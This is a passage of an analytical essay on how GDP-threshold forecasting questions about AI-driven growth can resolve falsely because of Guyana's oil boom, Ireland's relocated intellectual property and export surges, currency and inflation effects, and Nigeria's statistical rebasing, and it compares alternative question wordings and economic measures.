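Measuring growth from the previous peak counts only growth that comes after the recovery. For Japan, this excludes growth up to 1953 but includes growth over the next two decades. The wording doesn't distinguish an AI boom from an ordinary industrial boom, so the threshold still has to be high enough to exclude industrial booms.

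Comparing GDP with its earlier peak also requires data that reach back to that peak. Bosnia was a republic of Yugoslavia until 1992, and international GDP series for it begin only in the mid-1990s. A resolver using such a series would find no pre-war figure and would count all of the 89% growth in 1996 as new. The question's wording should therefore cover cases where the data begin after a collapse.

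Measuring growth from the previous peak avoids counting a recovery as new growth, but it can also miss AI-driven growth that follows a disaster. Suppose world output falls by 20% and AI then raises it by 30% in a single year. Output would be only 4% above its old peak (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), so a question that measures from the peak would not resolve YES that year, even though AI had caused the growth it was meant to detect.

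## Guyana's oil boom

The peak wording excludes recoveries but not Guyana's growth, because the country's output has reached a new high every year since oil production began in December 2019. Guyana is a small country on the north coast of South America, and ExxonMobil found oil 120 miles offshore in 2015. If current projections hold, the economy in 2026 will be nearly eight times its 2019 size.

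The growth rates for 2022 to 2024 come from the IMF's *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), a regular review of the country's economy. The figures for 2020 and 2021 are approximate, and the last column is calculated from the growth rates.

| Year | Real GDP | Oil GDP | Non-oil GDP | Level of real GDP (2019 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about +43% | started from almost nothing | fell | 143 |
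| 2021 | about +20% | – | – | 172 |
| 2022 | +63.3% | +127.2% | +11.5% | 281 |
| 2023 | +33.8% | +46.8% | +12.3% | 376 |
| 2024 | +43.6% | +57.7% | +13.1% | 540 |
| 2025 | over +19% | – | – | about 640 |
| 2026 (projected) | +22.3% | – | – | about 785 |

Guyana's economy grew by an average of 47% a year from 2022 to 2024, the highest rate in the world, and its output slightly more than tripled (1.633 × 1.338 × 1.436 = 3.14). Even in 2020, when the pandemic shrank the rest of the economy, the first oil raised total output by more than 40%.

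The 2025 figure comes from Ignite News' *No clear overheating or competitiveness pressures in Guyana's economy, IMF says* (2026). Growth picked up again in 2026. Output in the first half of the year was 33.3% higher than a year earlier, with oil and gas up 41.3% and the rest of the economy up 10.1%, according to Kaieteur News' *Pres. Ali touts 33.3% half-year growth* (2026). The government expected 20.8% growth for the full year. The IMF projects 22.3% (Prior, *IMF Projects 22.3% GDP Growth For Guyana*, 2026), and the World Bank projects 23.7% (Kaieteur News, *Guyana economy projected to grow 23.7% in 2026*, 2026).

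### How one ship moves the whole economy

Guyana's oil comes from a handful of production vessels, which stay anchored above the wells and process and store the oil until tankers collect it. The first could handle about 120,000 barrels a day, the next two about 220,000 each, and the fourth 250,000. At $70 a barrel, 250,000 barrels a day is worth about $6.4 billion a year, more than Guyana's 2019 GDP of about $5 billion. The same vessel would add about 0.02% to US GDP.

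Growth therefore jumps when a new vessel starts producing. The third vessel started up in November 2023, and the economy grew 49.7% year on year in the first half of 2024, according to the Department of Public Information's *Guyana staves off adverse external conditions to record 49.7 percent economic growth*. No vessel was added over the next year, and growth fell to 7.5% in the first half of 2025, according to the department's *Guyana's economy records 7.5 percent growth*. The fourth vessel began producing in August 2025, and growth was back above 30% by the first half of 2026.

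The full-year projections for 2026 are lower because the fourth vessel was already running in late 2025. If full-year growth is 22.3%, growth in the second half will be only about 13%.

Each new vessel also raises capacity by a smaller percentage than the last. The second almost tripled Guyana's production capacity, while the fourth raised it by about 45%. A fifth, for the Uaru field, should add 250,000 barrels a day, or about 31%. The IMF's 2025 projections, which included no fields beyond the sixth, showed growth falling to 1.1% in 2030, when oil production would be at a record high but no longer rising.

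The growth rates in the table imply that oil made up about 68% of real output in 2023. Oil output grew 57.7% in 2024, contributing about 39 of that year's 43.6 percentage points of growth. The rest of the economy contributed about four.

A fall in the oil price does not directly reduce real GDP. In 2023, the average price dropped from $99 to $82 a barrel, and Guyana's nominal GDP grew by just under 15% while its real GDP grew by 33.8%. A question with a 15% threshold would have resolved YES if it used real growth and NO if it used nominal growth.

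### Output that foreign companies own

GDP counts production where it takes place, whoever owns it. ExxonMobil holds about 45% of the main offshore block, and Chevron of the US and CNOOC of China hold the rest. The companies can take up to 75% of the oil to recover their costs, and they split the remainder equally with the state, which also receives a 2% royalty. When costs reach that ceiling, the state gets about 14.5% of the oil's value. Martinez (2026) reported in *Guyana Banked $2bn of Oil Money in Six Months* that the state banked about $2 billion in the first half of 2026, while the field made $12 billion.

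Using gross national income (GNI) instead of GDP hardly helps for Guyana. GNI subtracts income that foreigners earn in a country and adds what its residents earn abroad. The IMF's figures imply that, in current US dollars, Guyana's GDP grew by 45.7% in 2024 and its GNI by 45.1%. The companies sent home $2.2 billion in earnings that year, but the accounts classify their much larger cost recovery as a withdrawal of investment, so GNI does not subtract it.

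Guyana's growth reflects actual production of oil that people use, not a statistical illusion. The boom is a false positive only because the question was meant to be about AI.

### Equatorial Guinea

Guyana's boom has a close precedent in the small West African country of Equatorial Guinea. Mobil, which later merged with Exxon, found the offshore Zafiro field there in 1995 and began production the next year. According to World Bank figures, the economy grew roughly 150% in real terms in 1997. That was faster than Libya's rebound in 2012, and Equatorial Guinea was producing more than it ever had.

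Oil production peaked in the mid-2000s, and the economy shrank in most years after 2012. If the country now found another large field, the peak wording would exclude growth until output passed its old high. It would not have excluded the growth in 1997, so the wording may keep a second resource boom from triggering resolution but not a first.

### Guyana in the world total

The IMF projected Guyana's 2025 GDP at $25.8 billion, about 0.02% of world output at market exchange rates. Growth of 22.3% from that base accounts for about 0.005 of the 3.1 percentage points of world growth expected in 2026. The share is larger at purchasing power parity, but still under 0.05%. If every other economy grew by 3%, Guyana's would have to become more than 500 times larger in one year to bring world growth to 15%.

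### Filters that question writers use

Someone writing questions about individual countries can try to exclude cases like Guyana without mentioning AI. The table applies four such filters to Guyana and to other past and projected false positives. HDI is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Case | At least 1 million people | HDI of at least 0.80 | No resource booms | At least 1% of world output |
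|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guyana, 2022–24 | unclear | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Equatorial Guinea, 1997 | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Maldives, 2021 | excluded | excluded | admitted | excluded |
| Iraq, 2004 | admitted | excluded | unclear | excluded |
| Qatar, 2027 (projected) | admitted | admitted | unclear | excluded |

It is unclear whether Guyana passes the population filter. The IMF's 2025 review gives a population of 814,000 for 2023, while the IMF's country page gives 1.024 million. A minimum of five million would exclude Guyana but still admit Iraq. It would also exclude small, rich countries such as Luxembourg and Estonia, where a successful AI industry could show up in the national accounts sooner than in a large economy.

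A minimum HDI has a different weakness, because a boom raises the score. Guyana ranked 95th for 2022, with a score of about 0.74. Under the index's formula, doubling income per head would by itself add about 0.03, enough to lift Guyana over a minimum of 0.75. A minimum of 0.80 avoids this for now but would exclude China, which scored just below 0.80 for 2023. That is a worse problem, because a question about AI-driven growth should probably include China. India scored below 0.70 for 2023, so either minimum would exclude it.

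Limiting a question to rich countries does not reliably exclude Guyana, because classifications differ. The World Bank has classed Guyana as a high-income country since 2023, so a question limited to the Bank's high-income countries would have counted Guyana's 43.6% growth in 2024. The IMF still groups Guyana with emerging and middle-income economies, so a question limited to the IMF's advanced economies would have excluded that growth.

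Combining population and HDI filters, as one Manifold market does, removes most of the cases in the table but not every false positive. Ireland would pass both filters if the minimums were one million people and an HDI of 0.80.

To exclude resource booms, the question writer has to define them. Some resolvers would count the restart of existing production, as in Iraq in 2004 and Qatar in 2027, as a resource boom, and others would not. The rule could also exclude growth that AI caused, for instance if AI made it much cheaper to find and extract minerals.

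A more precise version would apply the threshold to non-oil GDP. That works for Guyana, where non-oil GDP grew 13.1% in 2024, below the 15% threshold. But some of that growth depended on oil. Government investment, which oil money partly financed, rose from 19.5% of non-oil GDP in 2022 to 36.0% in 2024. The IMF estimates that extra public investment worth 1% of non-oil GDP is associated with about half a percentage point more non-oil growth. Had non-oil growth reached 16%, the resolver would have had to decide how much of it to attribute to oil, which is the same kind of judgement an attribution clause requires for AI.

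Naming a large economy, or setting a minimum share of world output, is the most reliable of the four. American oil production more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, an increase about twelve times Guyana's output in 2024, yet annual US economic growth never went much above 3%. But such a question would miss AI-driven growth in a small, specialised economy. It also doesn't exclude rebounds, so US growth in the rebound quarter of 2020 would still pass a quarterly threshold.

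### The five wordings and a resource boom

| Wording | X = 15 | X = 30 | Deciding figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | YES for Guyana | YES for Guyana | growth of 63.3% in 2022 implies at least one quarter above both thresholds |
| Yearly | YES for Guyana; NO for the world | the same | 63.3%, 33.8% and 43.6% in 2022–24; about 0.005 points of world growth in 2026 |
| Peak | YES for Guyana; NO for the world | the same | every year was a new peak, so the growth rates are the same as in the yearly row |
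| Any-country | YES | YES | Guyana alone is enough |
| Attributed | NO | NO | the growth came from oil |

Guyana's economy grew by more than 15% in every year from 2020 to 2025, and by more than 30% in four of those years. In 2021, when Guyana's growth fell short of 30%, the Maldives grew by more than 30%. A question about whether any country would grow by more than 30% in a given year would therefore have resolved YES five years in a row.

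Forecasters can see an oil boom coming years ahead, unlike a war or a pandemic, because companies announce each vessel long before it arrives. In its 2025 review, the IMF projected that Guyana's economy would grow by 21.0% in 2027. Anyone who knows this should put the chance that some country grows by more than 15% that year close to 100%, whatever they think about AI.

The warning is less useful for predicting which year will pass a particular threshold. In late 2023 the IMF projected growth of 26.6% for 2024, but the economy grew 43.6%. It projected 10.3% for 2025, and growth exceeded 19%. The first error would change the answer at a 30% threshold, and the second at 15%. The outcome can depend on how soon a new vessel starts producing and how quickly it reaches full production.

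A resolver can easily reach the right answer under the attributed wording. Oil companies do use AI in exploration and drilling, but ExxonMobil made its discovery in 2015, and the fields would have produced oil without recent advances in AI. Even if AI caused all of Guyana's non-oil growth in 2024, it would account for only about four of the 43.6 percentage points.

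## Ireland's 2015 growth figure

Ireland's real GDP grew by 26.3% in 2015, according to the annual accounts that its Central Statistics Office (CSO) published in July 2016. A few multinational companies had moved valuable assets, mostly intellectual property, to their Irish subsidiaries, and the income from those assets became part of Irish output. The CSO, in *Ireland’s Economic Growth Figures* (2016), called growth on this scale unprecedented among OECD economies.

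The CSO had previously estimated 7.8%. The finance minister told Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2016), that the revision largely reflected a small number of multinationals and factors with "limited impact on actual activity". Eurostat, in *Irish GDP revision* (2016), judged the new figure plausible and also published it, so a resolver would have found no official reason to reject it.

Later revisions lowered real growth only slightly, to about 25%, and raised nominal growth from 32.4% to 35.7%. DBnomics' *Gross National Disposable Income and its Use* (2025), a copy of a CSO table, gives the latest nominal levels as €200.6 billion for 2014 and €272.3 billion for 2015. A question with a 30% threshold would therefore have resolved NO on real growth and YES on nominal growth.

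### How moving an asset raises GDP

The process began when multinationals transferred patents, software and designs to Irish subsidiaries, partly because Ireland's corporation tax was low. Some companies moved individual assets, while in other cases the CSO reclassified a company's whole balance sheet as Irish. The Independent put the total transferred in 2015 at €300 billion, about one and a half times Ireland's GDP the year before. Outside economists generally think Apple was the largest of these companies, though the CSO does not name them.

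The Irish subsidiaries then used the intellectual property in contract manufacturing, in which a company owns a product's design and pays another firm to make it. The goods can go from a factory in Asia to customers in Europe without entering Ireland, but they still count as Irish exports because an Irish company owns them when they are sold. Irish exports rose by 34.4% in 2015 and imports by 21.7%, as O'Donoghue (2016) reported in *The second-best eurozone economy grew 5% in 2015*.

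Suppose an Irish subsidiary sells a device for €100 and pays a foreign factory €40 to make it. Irish exports rise by €100, imports rise by €40, and GDP rises by the remaining €60, even though the company has not hired anyone in Ireland or made any more devices. Before the transfer, that €60 would have appeared in the accounts of whichever country held the design.

The transfer itself adds little to GDP. If the subsidiary buys the design from abroad, investment and imports rise by the same amount and cancel out. GDP rises because the design earns income each year, so growth jumps once and output stays at the higher level for as long as the asset remains. In 2016, Irish GDP at current prices grew by only 1.3%.

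The assets also increased Ireland's capital stock and therefore its depreciation, the yearly loss in value as assets age. Depreciation on imported research and traded intellectual property rose from €5.1 billion in 2014 to €30.1 billion in 2015, according to the CSO's *Modified Gross National Income at Current and Constant Market Prices*. GDP, a gross measure, does not subtract depreciation.

The OECD explained in *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) that national accountants assign an asset to its economic owner, the business that bears the risks and receives the rewards. If the companies had moved only the legal title, the Irish subsidiary would have counted as a channel for royalties, and GDP would not have jumped. The OECD judged that decision-making and control appeared to have moved too.

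People still disagree about whether the output belongs in Ireland's accounts. The OECD pointed out that GDP would have risen just as much if an independent Irish company had bought the same assets, which few people would have found strange. The economists Khder, Montornès and Ragache (2020) emphasised that the assets already existed and that neither employment nor physical capital had grown to match. They wanted clearer rules on economic ownership so that countries would record such transfers consistently. The OECD's point explains why the figure would still count in a forecasting question, even though it is a false positive for the reasons the economists gave.

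### Jobs and spending in the same year

The CSO published these figures alongside the growth rate.

| | 2014 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | €193.2 billion | €243.9 billion | +26.3% |
| Household consumption | €87.8 billion | €91.7 billion | +4.5% |
| Employment | 1,913,900 | 1,963,600 | +2.6% |
| Retail sales volume (index) | 98.6 | 106.7 | +8.2% |

Ireland's economy was doing well in 2015 even without the transfers. It was recovering from a banking crisis, and employment rose by about 50,000. But the OECD put the rise in households' real disposable income at 4.6%, far below the 26% growth figure.

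Output per worker rose by about 23% (1.263 ÷ 1.026 = 1.231). Someone looking for signs of automation might expect this pattern, with output rising much faster than employment and most of the gain going to the owners of software and other intangible assets. A resolver who checked employment to see whether AI was responsible could easily have wrongly concluded that it was.

### Modified gross national income

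The CSO responded by convening a review group, which recommended a new measure called modified gross national income, or GNI*. Ordinary GNI already subtracts the profits that belong to foreign owners. But those profits are calculated after depreciation, so the part of a subsidiary's income that covers depreciation stays in GNI.

In the earlier example, if the design loses €25 of its value each year, the profit is €35 and GNI rises by €25 (60 − 35). GNI* also subtracts the €25 of depreciation, so it does not rise.

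GNI* makes three subtractions from GNI:

- depreciation on imported research services and traded intellectual property
- depreciation on aircraft that Irish companies own and lease to airlines
- the income of redomiciled companies, which have moved their headquarters to Ireland but still have mostly foreign shareholders

According to the CSO's 2019 figures, GNI* at current prices rose 9.4%, from €148.7 billion in 2014 to €162.7 billion in 2015. In real terms it fell by 0.4%. Those two rates imply that prices rose by almost 10%, although Irish consumer prices barely changed that year. The most likely explanation is the fall in the euro, which raised the euro value of multinationals' sales abroad. Neither rate is a good estimate of how fast the domestic economy grew, but both are well below 15%.

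Ordinary gross national income (GNI) would not have been a safe alternative to GDP. O'Donoghue reported a first estimate of 18.7% growth in real gross national product, which differs from GNI only by some EU taxes and subsidies. That would have passed a 15% threshold. By 2019, the CSO's figures showed real GNI growth of 13.7% for 2015, which is below that threshold.

The CSO first published GNI* in 2017 and an inflation-adjusted version in 2019, so anyone writing a question before the 2015 jump could not have used it.

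### The tariff boom of 2025

Ireland's GDP surged again in 2025, when companies rushed pharmaceuticals to the US before new tariffs took effect. In a statement on gov.ie (2025), the finance department attributed most of the first quarter's growth in goods exports to these early shipments and expected the effect to unwind during the year.

The CSO's estimate of the surge changed over time. The CSO's *Key Findings* (2025) gives the first three estimates for the first quarter of 2025, and the CSO's quarterly accounts of September 2026 give the latest. The annualised rates are calculated from these estimates.

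| Estimate published | Quarterly growth | Annualised rate | X = 15 | X = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 3.2% | 13.4% | NO | NO |
| June 2025 | 9.7% | 44.8% | YES | YES |
| July 2025 | 7.4% | 33.1% | YES | YES |
| September 2026 | 6.3% | 27.8% | YES | NO |

Modified domestic demand, which counts household, government and investment spending but excludes intellectual property and leased aircraft, grew by 2.0% in that quarter according to the July estimate. The current estimate is 2.7%.

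GDP in the first half of 2025 was 18.5% higher than a year earlier, according to RTÉ's *Exports push GDP 18.5% higher in first half of 2025* (2025). On the latest quarterly levels, the increase was 14.2%. Full-year growth was lower because exports weakened after the rush. The first estimate was almost 13%, according to the Irish Times' *Economy grows by almost 13% in GDP terms last year* (2026). The CSO reduced that to 12.3% in March 2026 and to 8.0% in July, in *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026). On the July figures, modified domestic demand and real GNI* both grew by 4.7%, and household consumption grew by 2.6%.

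The tariff deadline was probably not the only cause. The ingredients for the weight-loss drugs Mounjaro and Zepbound come from Ireland, and demand for both drugs was growing quickly. Unlike the goods made under contract in 2015, these were made in Ireland, though patents still account for much of their high value.

The unwinding then produced an even larger quarterly false positive. GDP fell by 3.3% in the last quarter of 2025 and by 7.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The CSO's *Quarterly National Accounts and International Accounts Quarter 2 2026* (2026) then reported a rise of 10.2% in the second quarter, or about 47% annualised. Output was still 4.5% below its level in early 2025, and modified domestic demand had fallen by 0.8%. The preliminary estimate for the quarter had been 3.9%, or 16.5% annualised, so the revision raised the annualised figure above 30%.

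GDP continued to rise in the third quarter, by a preliminary estimate of 5.5%, or about 24% annualised. The Irish Times' *Irish economy grows by 5.5% in GDP terms in third quarter* (2026) linked the growth to multinational exports. Fuller results in December also showed growth, but at a slower pace than in the spring, according to The Irish Times' *GDP continues to rise, but pace of economic growth begins to slow* (2026).

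### Why Ireland is hard to exclude

Most safeguards against the earlier false positives would not exclude Ireland in 2015. It had nearly five million people and a very high HDI, so it passes the population and development filters that exclude Guyana. The IMF also classes it as an advanced economy. Ireland's growth that year contradicts the claim, in one Manifold market about AI-driven growth, that no developed country has grown by 20% in a year.

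The peak wording would not exclude Ireland's 2015 growth either. At current prices, Irish output in 2014 was already above its 2007 peak, so the 2015 growth was not a recovery from the banking crisis. A clause about resource booms would not apply, and a clause about unreliable data would be hard to invoke because both the CSO and Eurostat stood behind the figure.

Ireland had another such year in 2021, when real GDP grew by 16.6% according to the CSO's current annual series, up from a first estimate of about 13.5%. Irish GDP had also grown in 2020, so its 2021 level was another new peak. A question about any advanced economy growing by more than 15% would have resolved YES twice within seven years because of Ireland alone.

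Repeating Ireland's 2015 growth would now take a larger transfer of assets. Real GDP rose by about €51 billion that year, which would be 8.4% of Ireland's 2025 GDP of €602 billion. To raise output by 15%, companies would have to move assets that generate about €90 billion a year. But they could instead move assets to a smaller economy, such as Luxembourg, where an extra €51 billion would raise GDP by more than half.

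Requiring a minimum share of world output excludes Ireland, which produced roughly 0.3% of the total before the jump. Setting the threshold on world growth also avoids the problem, because Ireland's 2015 growth would have added less than 0.1 percentage points even if no other country's output had fallen. In principle it should have added nothing, because the output credited to Ireland should have disappeared from other countries' accounts.

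### Would another measure work better?

A question writer could avoid GDP. The table compares the alternatives in the three years when Irish GDP grew unusually fast. The 2021 figures are calculated from the CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*, except consumption, which comes from the CSO's annual series. Net national income is GNI minus all depreciation.

| Real growth | 2015 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
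| GDP | 26.3% (first figure) | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| GNI* | −0.4% | 14.0% | 4.7% |
| Net national income | 6.4% (current prices) | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Modified domestic demand | – | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Household consumption | 4.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |

GNI* would have given the right answer at a 15% threshold in all three years, but only narrowly in 2021. At current prices, it grew by 16.5% that year and would have given the wrong answer. It also exists only for Ireland, so it cannot resolve a question about every country, and the statistical office that created it to deal with one problem can change its definition to deal with another.

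Net national income is available for many countries and, according to the CSO, closely follows GNI*. But the two diverged in 2021, when net national income grew 19.6%, which would have been a false positive at a 15% threshold. Part of the gap came from the income of redomiciled companies, which net national income includes and GNI* excludes. That income more than doubled to €10.6 billion. Both measures would miss AI-driven output if the profits went to foreign owners, even if the AI systems and the people using them were in Ireland.

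Modified domestic demand stays furthest from the threshold, partly because it ignores exports. If AI made Irish companies far more productive and they sold the extra output abroad, the measure would rise only as they or their workers spent the money. It would also count a data centre's imported computers as demand, although another country produced them. The Central Bank of Ireland has warned that multinational investment affects even the modified measures, according to the Irish Examiner's *Modified domestic demand to grow by almost 4%, says Central Bank*. In gov.ie's *Tánaiste welcomes continued solid performance of domestic economy in Q3* (2025), the finance minister cautioned that growth of 5% in the third quarter of 2025 might be an overstatement.

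Household consumption is harder for a multinational to distort, and many countries publish it. It can still jump in a rebound, as in 2021, when Irish consumption rose by 9.1% but remained 1.4% below its 2019 level. A bigger problem is that AI-driven growth might not reach households for years. If investment in AI took a rising share of output, consumption could lag far behind GDP.

Employment is the worst of these to use as the main test. It correctly shows that little happened in Ireland in 2015, but AI that replaced workers could raise output while employment stayed the same or fell.

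Consumption seems most useful as a second condition. A question could require GDP growth to pass 15% or 30% and consumption growth to pass a much lower threshold, perhaps 10%. Ireland would have failed that test in all three years. But the question might resolve late, or miss an AI boom that consisted mainly of investment.

The OECD considered removing relocated intellectual property from GDP, which would be a more direct solution, but concluded that this was impossible. Statisticians would have to invent prices to replace those that multinationals charge their own subsidiaries, and confidentiality laws prevent national offices from sharing the company data they would need. FitzGerald (2017), an economist at Trinity College Dublin, proposed separate accounts showing how changes in the economy affect the welfare of Irish residents. These accounts would help someone resolving a forecasting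 question only if the rules allowed some judgement rather than requiring the headline figure.

### The five wordings and relocated assets

The table covers Ireland alone.

| Wording | 2015, X = 15 | 2015, X = 30 | 2025, X = 15 | 2025, X = 30 | Deciding figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | YES | YES | YES | YES in mid-2025, NO on current data | output rose by roughly a fifth in the first quarter of 2015; 27.8% annualised in the first quarter of 2025 |
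| Yearly | YES | NO | NO | NO | 26.3% at first and about 25% now; 12.3% and then 8.0% |
| Peak | YES | NO | NO | NO | both years set new peaks |
| Any-country | YES | NO | NO | NO | same as the yearly row |
| Attributed | NO | NO | NO | NO | asset transfers in 2015; no yearly growth above 15% in 2025 |

The attributed wording works for 2015 because the assets had nothing to do with recent AI. It could fail if an AI company transferred the rights to its models to an Irish subsidiary and Ireland's GDP rose by 20% as a result. A resolver could reasonably say that AI caused the growth, since there would have been no income to transfer without it. But the transfer would only have moved that income from another country's accounts to Ireland's, without increasing what the AI produced.

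Technology companies already account for much of Ireland's growth. The information and communication sector contributed €16.7 billion of the €44.8 billion rise in real GDP in 2025. Question writers who include an attribution clause should therefore specify whether it counts AI income that a company has only moved from one country to another.

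## Exchange rates, inflation and statistical revisions

World GDP rose by 21.7% in 1973 in current US dollars, but by only 6.4% in real terms. Most of the increase came from rising prices and a falling dollar, unlike in Ireland, where companies moved real income from one country's accounts to another's. Statistical offices also change their sources and methods, so a resolver who compares figures from before and after such a change can mistake it for growth.

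### World output in current dollars

The World Bank converts each country's GDP into dollars at that year's official exchange rate and adds up the results, according to the notes to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). When the dollar falls, the same output in euros or yen is worth more dollars.

The US accounts for about 26% of world output, based on the IMF projections in Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which leaves 74% in other countries. Suppose every other currency gains 15% against the dollar and nothing else changes. A world total of 100 becomes

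26 + 74 × 1.15 = 111.1,

so measured output rises by 11% although nobody has produced anything extra. With no growth or inflation, the other currencies would have to gain about 20% to push the total up by 15%, and about 41% to push it up by 30%. If output and prices each rise by 3% everywhere, gains of about 11% and 30% are enough. Some governments peg their currencies to the dollar, so in practice the remaining currencies would have to gain more.

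World output growth has passed the 15% threshold this way several times. The dollar totals below come from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2024), a copy of the World Bank series that starts in 1960. The real growth rates come from Worldometer's *Global Real GDP (Infation Adjusted, "Constant") 1960-2023*, which also uses World Bank data.

| Year | World GDP, trillions of current dollars | Growth in current dollars | Real growth |
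|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 3.83 | +15.6% | +5.6% |
| 1973 | 4.66 | +21.7% | +6.4% |
| 1978 | 8.70 | +18.3% | +4.2% |
| 1979 | 10.11 | +16.2% | +4.2% |
| 1986 | 15.35 | +17.9% | +3.2% |
| 2021 | 97.53 | +14.0% | +6.4% |

The first five are the only years in this edition of the data that exceed 15%, and none exceeds 30%. Each set a new record, so measuring from the previous peak would not have helped. That method would have made a difference in 2021, when the total was only 10.9% above its 2019 level.

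The clearest currency effect is in 1986, because American prices rose by only about 2% that year. The IMF's dollar totals, in DBnomics' *World* (2022), also show a rise of 17.9%. The dollar had been falling since early 1985. It averaged about 239 yen in 1985 and 169 in 1986, so Japan's GDP in dollars rose by nearly half while its real GDP grew by about 3%. A question about any country growing by 30% would have resolved YES on the dollar figures, even if it had excluded small or unimportant economies. In 1979, by contrast, inflation contributed more to the rise than the exchange rate did.

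A rising dollar causes the opposite error. In 2015 world GDP fell by 5.7% in current dollars while real output grew by 3.1%. If AI had raised real growth that year to 20%, with the same prices and exchange rates, GDP in current dollars would have risen by only about 10%, and a question with a 15% threshold on that measure would have resolved negatively.

Real growth at constant exchange rates avoids both errors. The World Bank first removes price changes from each country's GDP in its own currency, then converts every year's figure at a single base year's exchange rate, so later currency movements cannot affect any country's growth rate. A question can specify "the annual percentage change in world real GDP in constant US dollars, as published by the World Bank". The word "real" in Metaculus's *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* is enough to exclude a year like 1986.

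Totals at purchasing power parity (PPP) avoid swings in market exchange rates, but they can still include inflation. The IMF's figures for world output at PPP rose 11.0%, from $157.1 trillion in 2021 to $174.4 trillion in 2022, while real growth was 3.8%. At market exchange rates, the total rose by only 4.3% because the dollar was strong. A question therefore needs to specify real growth even if it uses PPP.

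### Doubling nominal GDP

Manifold's *Will AGI cause US nominal GDP to at least double* covers 2025 to 2035. Its title includes the word "cause", but its resolution criteria do not mention AI. The market resolves YES if the Bureau of Economic Analysis' current-dollar GDP for 2035 is at least twice the 2025 figure, and the criteria exclude real GDP.

Doubling in ten years takes growth of 7.2% a year (2^(1/10) = 1.0718). Real growth g and inflation p are enough if they average at least

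(1 + g)(1 + p) = 1.0718.

| Average real growth | Average inflation needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.1% |
| 2% | 5.1% |
| 2.5% | 4.6% |
| 3% | 4.1% |
| 4% | 3.1% |
| 5.1% | 2.0% |

The last row, with normal inflation and real growth about twice its usual rate, is close to what the title suggests. The other rows depend less and less on AI. In April 2026 the IMF projected American growth of 2.3% for the year, slowing to 1.8% by 2031. At those rates, inflation averaging about 5% would resolve the market YES. Inflation wouldn't have to be high every year. With real growth of 2.3%, four years of 10% inflation and six years of 2% would be enough.

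In an ordinary decade, with real growth and inflation of 2% a year each, nominal GDP would rise by only 49%, which is short of doubling. One trader on the market considered 3% inflation and 2.5% growth, which would raise it by 72%, and thought the further 1.7 percentage points a year needed to double it were "not implausible". The trader assumed that extra inflation would count as much as extra growth, which is correct under the criteria.

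According to the market's background section, nominal GDP has historically taken 15 to 20 years to double. That fits recent decades, but nominal GDP more than doubled in both the 1970s and the 1980s, rising from about $1.1 trillion in 1970 to $2.9 trillion in 1980 and $6.0 trillion in 1990. Real growth averaged only a little over 3% a year over that period.

The market's price rose from 42% in March 2025 to 69% by February 2026. The market had only 14 traders, so its price is weak evidence. Even if traders were well informed, the price would combine the chance of an AI boom with the chance of a decade like the 1970s, and a reader could not separate the two.

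Nominal GDP can also understate an AI boom. If AI raised real growth to 6% a year and lowered prices by 1% a year, real output would rise by 79% over the decade, but nominal GDP would rise by only 62% and the market would resolve NO.

A related market, Manifold's *When AI has achieved AGI, will U.S. nominal GDP at least double*, starts its ten-year period only after a widely recognised declaration of AGI. The growth must therefore come after AGI, but ten years of 5% inflation could still produce a YES.

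Replacing "current-dollar GDP" with "real GDP" would fix the inflation problem in both markets. American real GDP last doubled within ten years around the Second World War, so the change would also make an accidental YES resolution much less likely.

The problem is much worse for a question that covers every country and uses nominal GDP in local currency. Argentina's nominal GDP roughly tripled in 2024 because of inflation, while its real GDP fell by 1.3%.

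### Rebasing in Nigeria and Ghana

Nigeria's official estimate of its 2013 GDP rose by 89% in 2014, when the country's National Bureau of Statistics rebased its GDP estimates, which means updating their base year, sources and coverage. The UN Statistical Commission recommends rebasing every five years, but Nigeria had not done so since 1990. The bureau's *Measuring Better* gives the old and new estimates in trillions of naira at current prices.

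| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old series | 33.98 | 37.41 | 40.54 | 42.40 |
| New series | 54.20 | 63.26 | 71.19 | 80.22 (forecast) |
| Difference | +59.5% | +69.1% | +75.6% | +89.2% |

The 89% is the difference between two estimates for the same year, so it isn't growth. Nominal growth in 2013 was 4.6% on the old series and 12.7% on the new one. Comparing the old series' 2012 figure with the new series' 2013 figure would give a growth rate of 98%.

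The new accounts included output that the old ones had omitted. The Bureau expanded its list of businesses from 83,733 establishments to 851,628. Its estimate for telecommunications and information services in 2010 rose from ₦0.26 trillion to ₦4.93 trillion, and the Bureau added a separate line for film and music production. The estimate for crude oil fell by about 40%.

Most of the change in Nigeria's GDP had little to do with the base year, despite the name "rebasing". The IMF's *Benchmarking and Rebasing National Accounts* defines rebasing in the strict sense as using a more recent year's prices to calculate real GDP. That doesn't affect nominal GDP, which already uses current prices. Nigeria's nominal figures rose because statisticians incorporated new sources and coverage, which they call benchmarking.

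A similar revision in 2010 raised Ghana's measured GDP by roughly 60%, according to Oxford Business Group. The Nigerian bureau listed the effects of rebasing in 24 other countries. GDP rose by more than 15% in seven of them and by more than 30% in four: Nicaragua, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana and Burundi. It fell in eight, with the largest drop, 11.6%, in Paraguay.

A statistical office can prevent the false jump by linking the two series. It multiplies the old series' earlier figures by the ratio of the new figure to the old one in a year that both series cover. For Nigeria in 2010, the ratio is 54.20 ÷ 33.98 = 1.595. Suppose the old series stood at 100 in 2009 and 107 in 2010. The new figure for 2010 would be 170.7, which looks like growth of 70.7% if the 2009 figure stays at 100. Linking raises the 2009 figure to 159.5, which brings growth back to 7%.

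Linking keeps the old growth rates, which may be too low. Nigeria's phone companies and film studios had grown gradually without being counted in the national accounts. If the missing 59.5% had built up evenly over 20 years, true growth would have been about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than the old series showed. To find out when the missing growth happened, statisticians have to recalculate the earlier years from whatever records survive.

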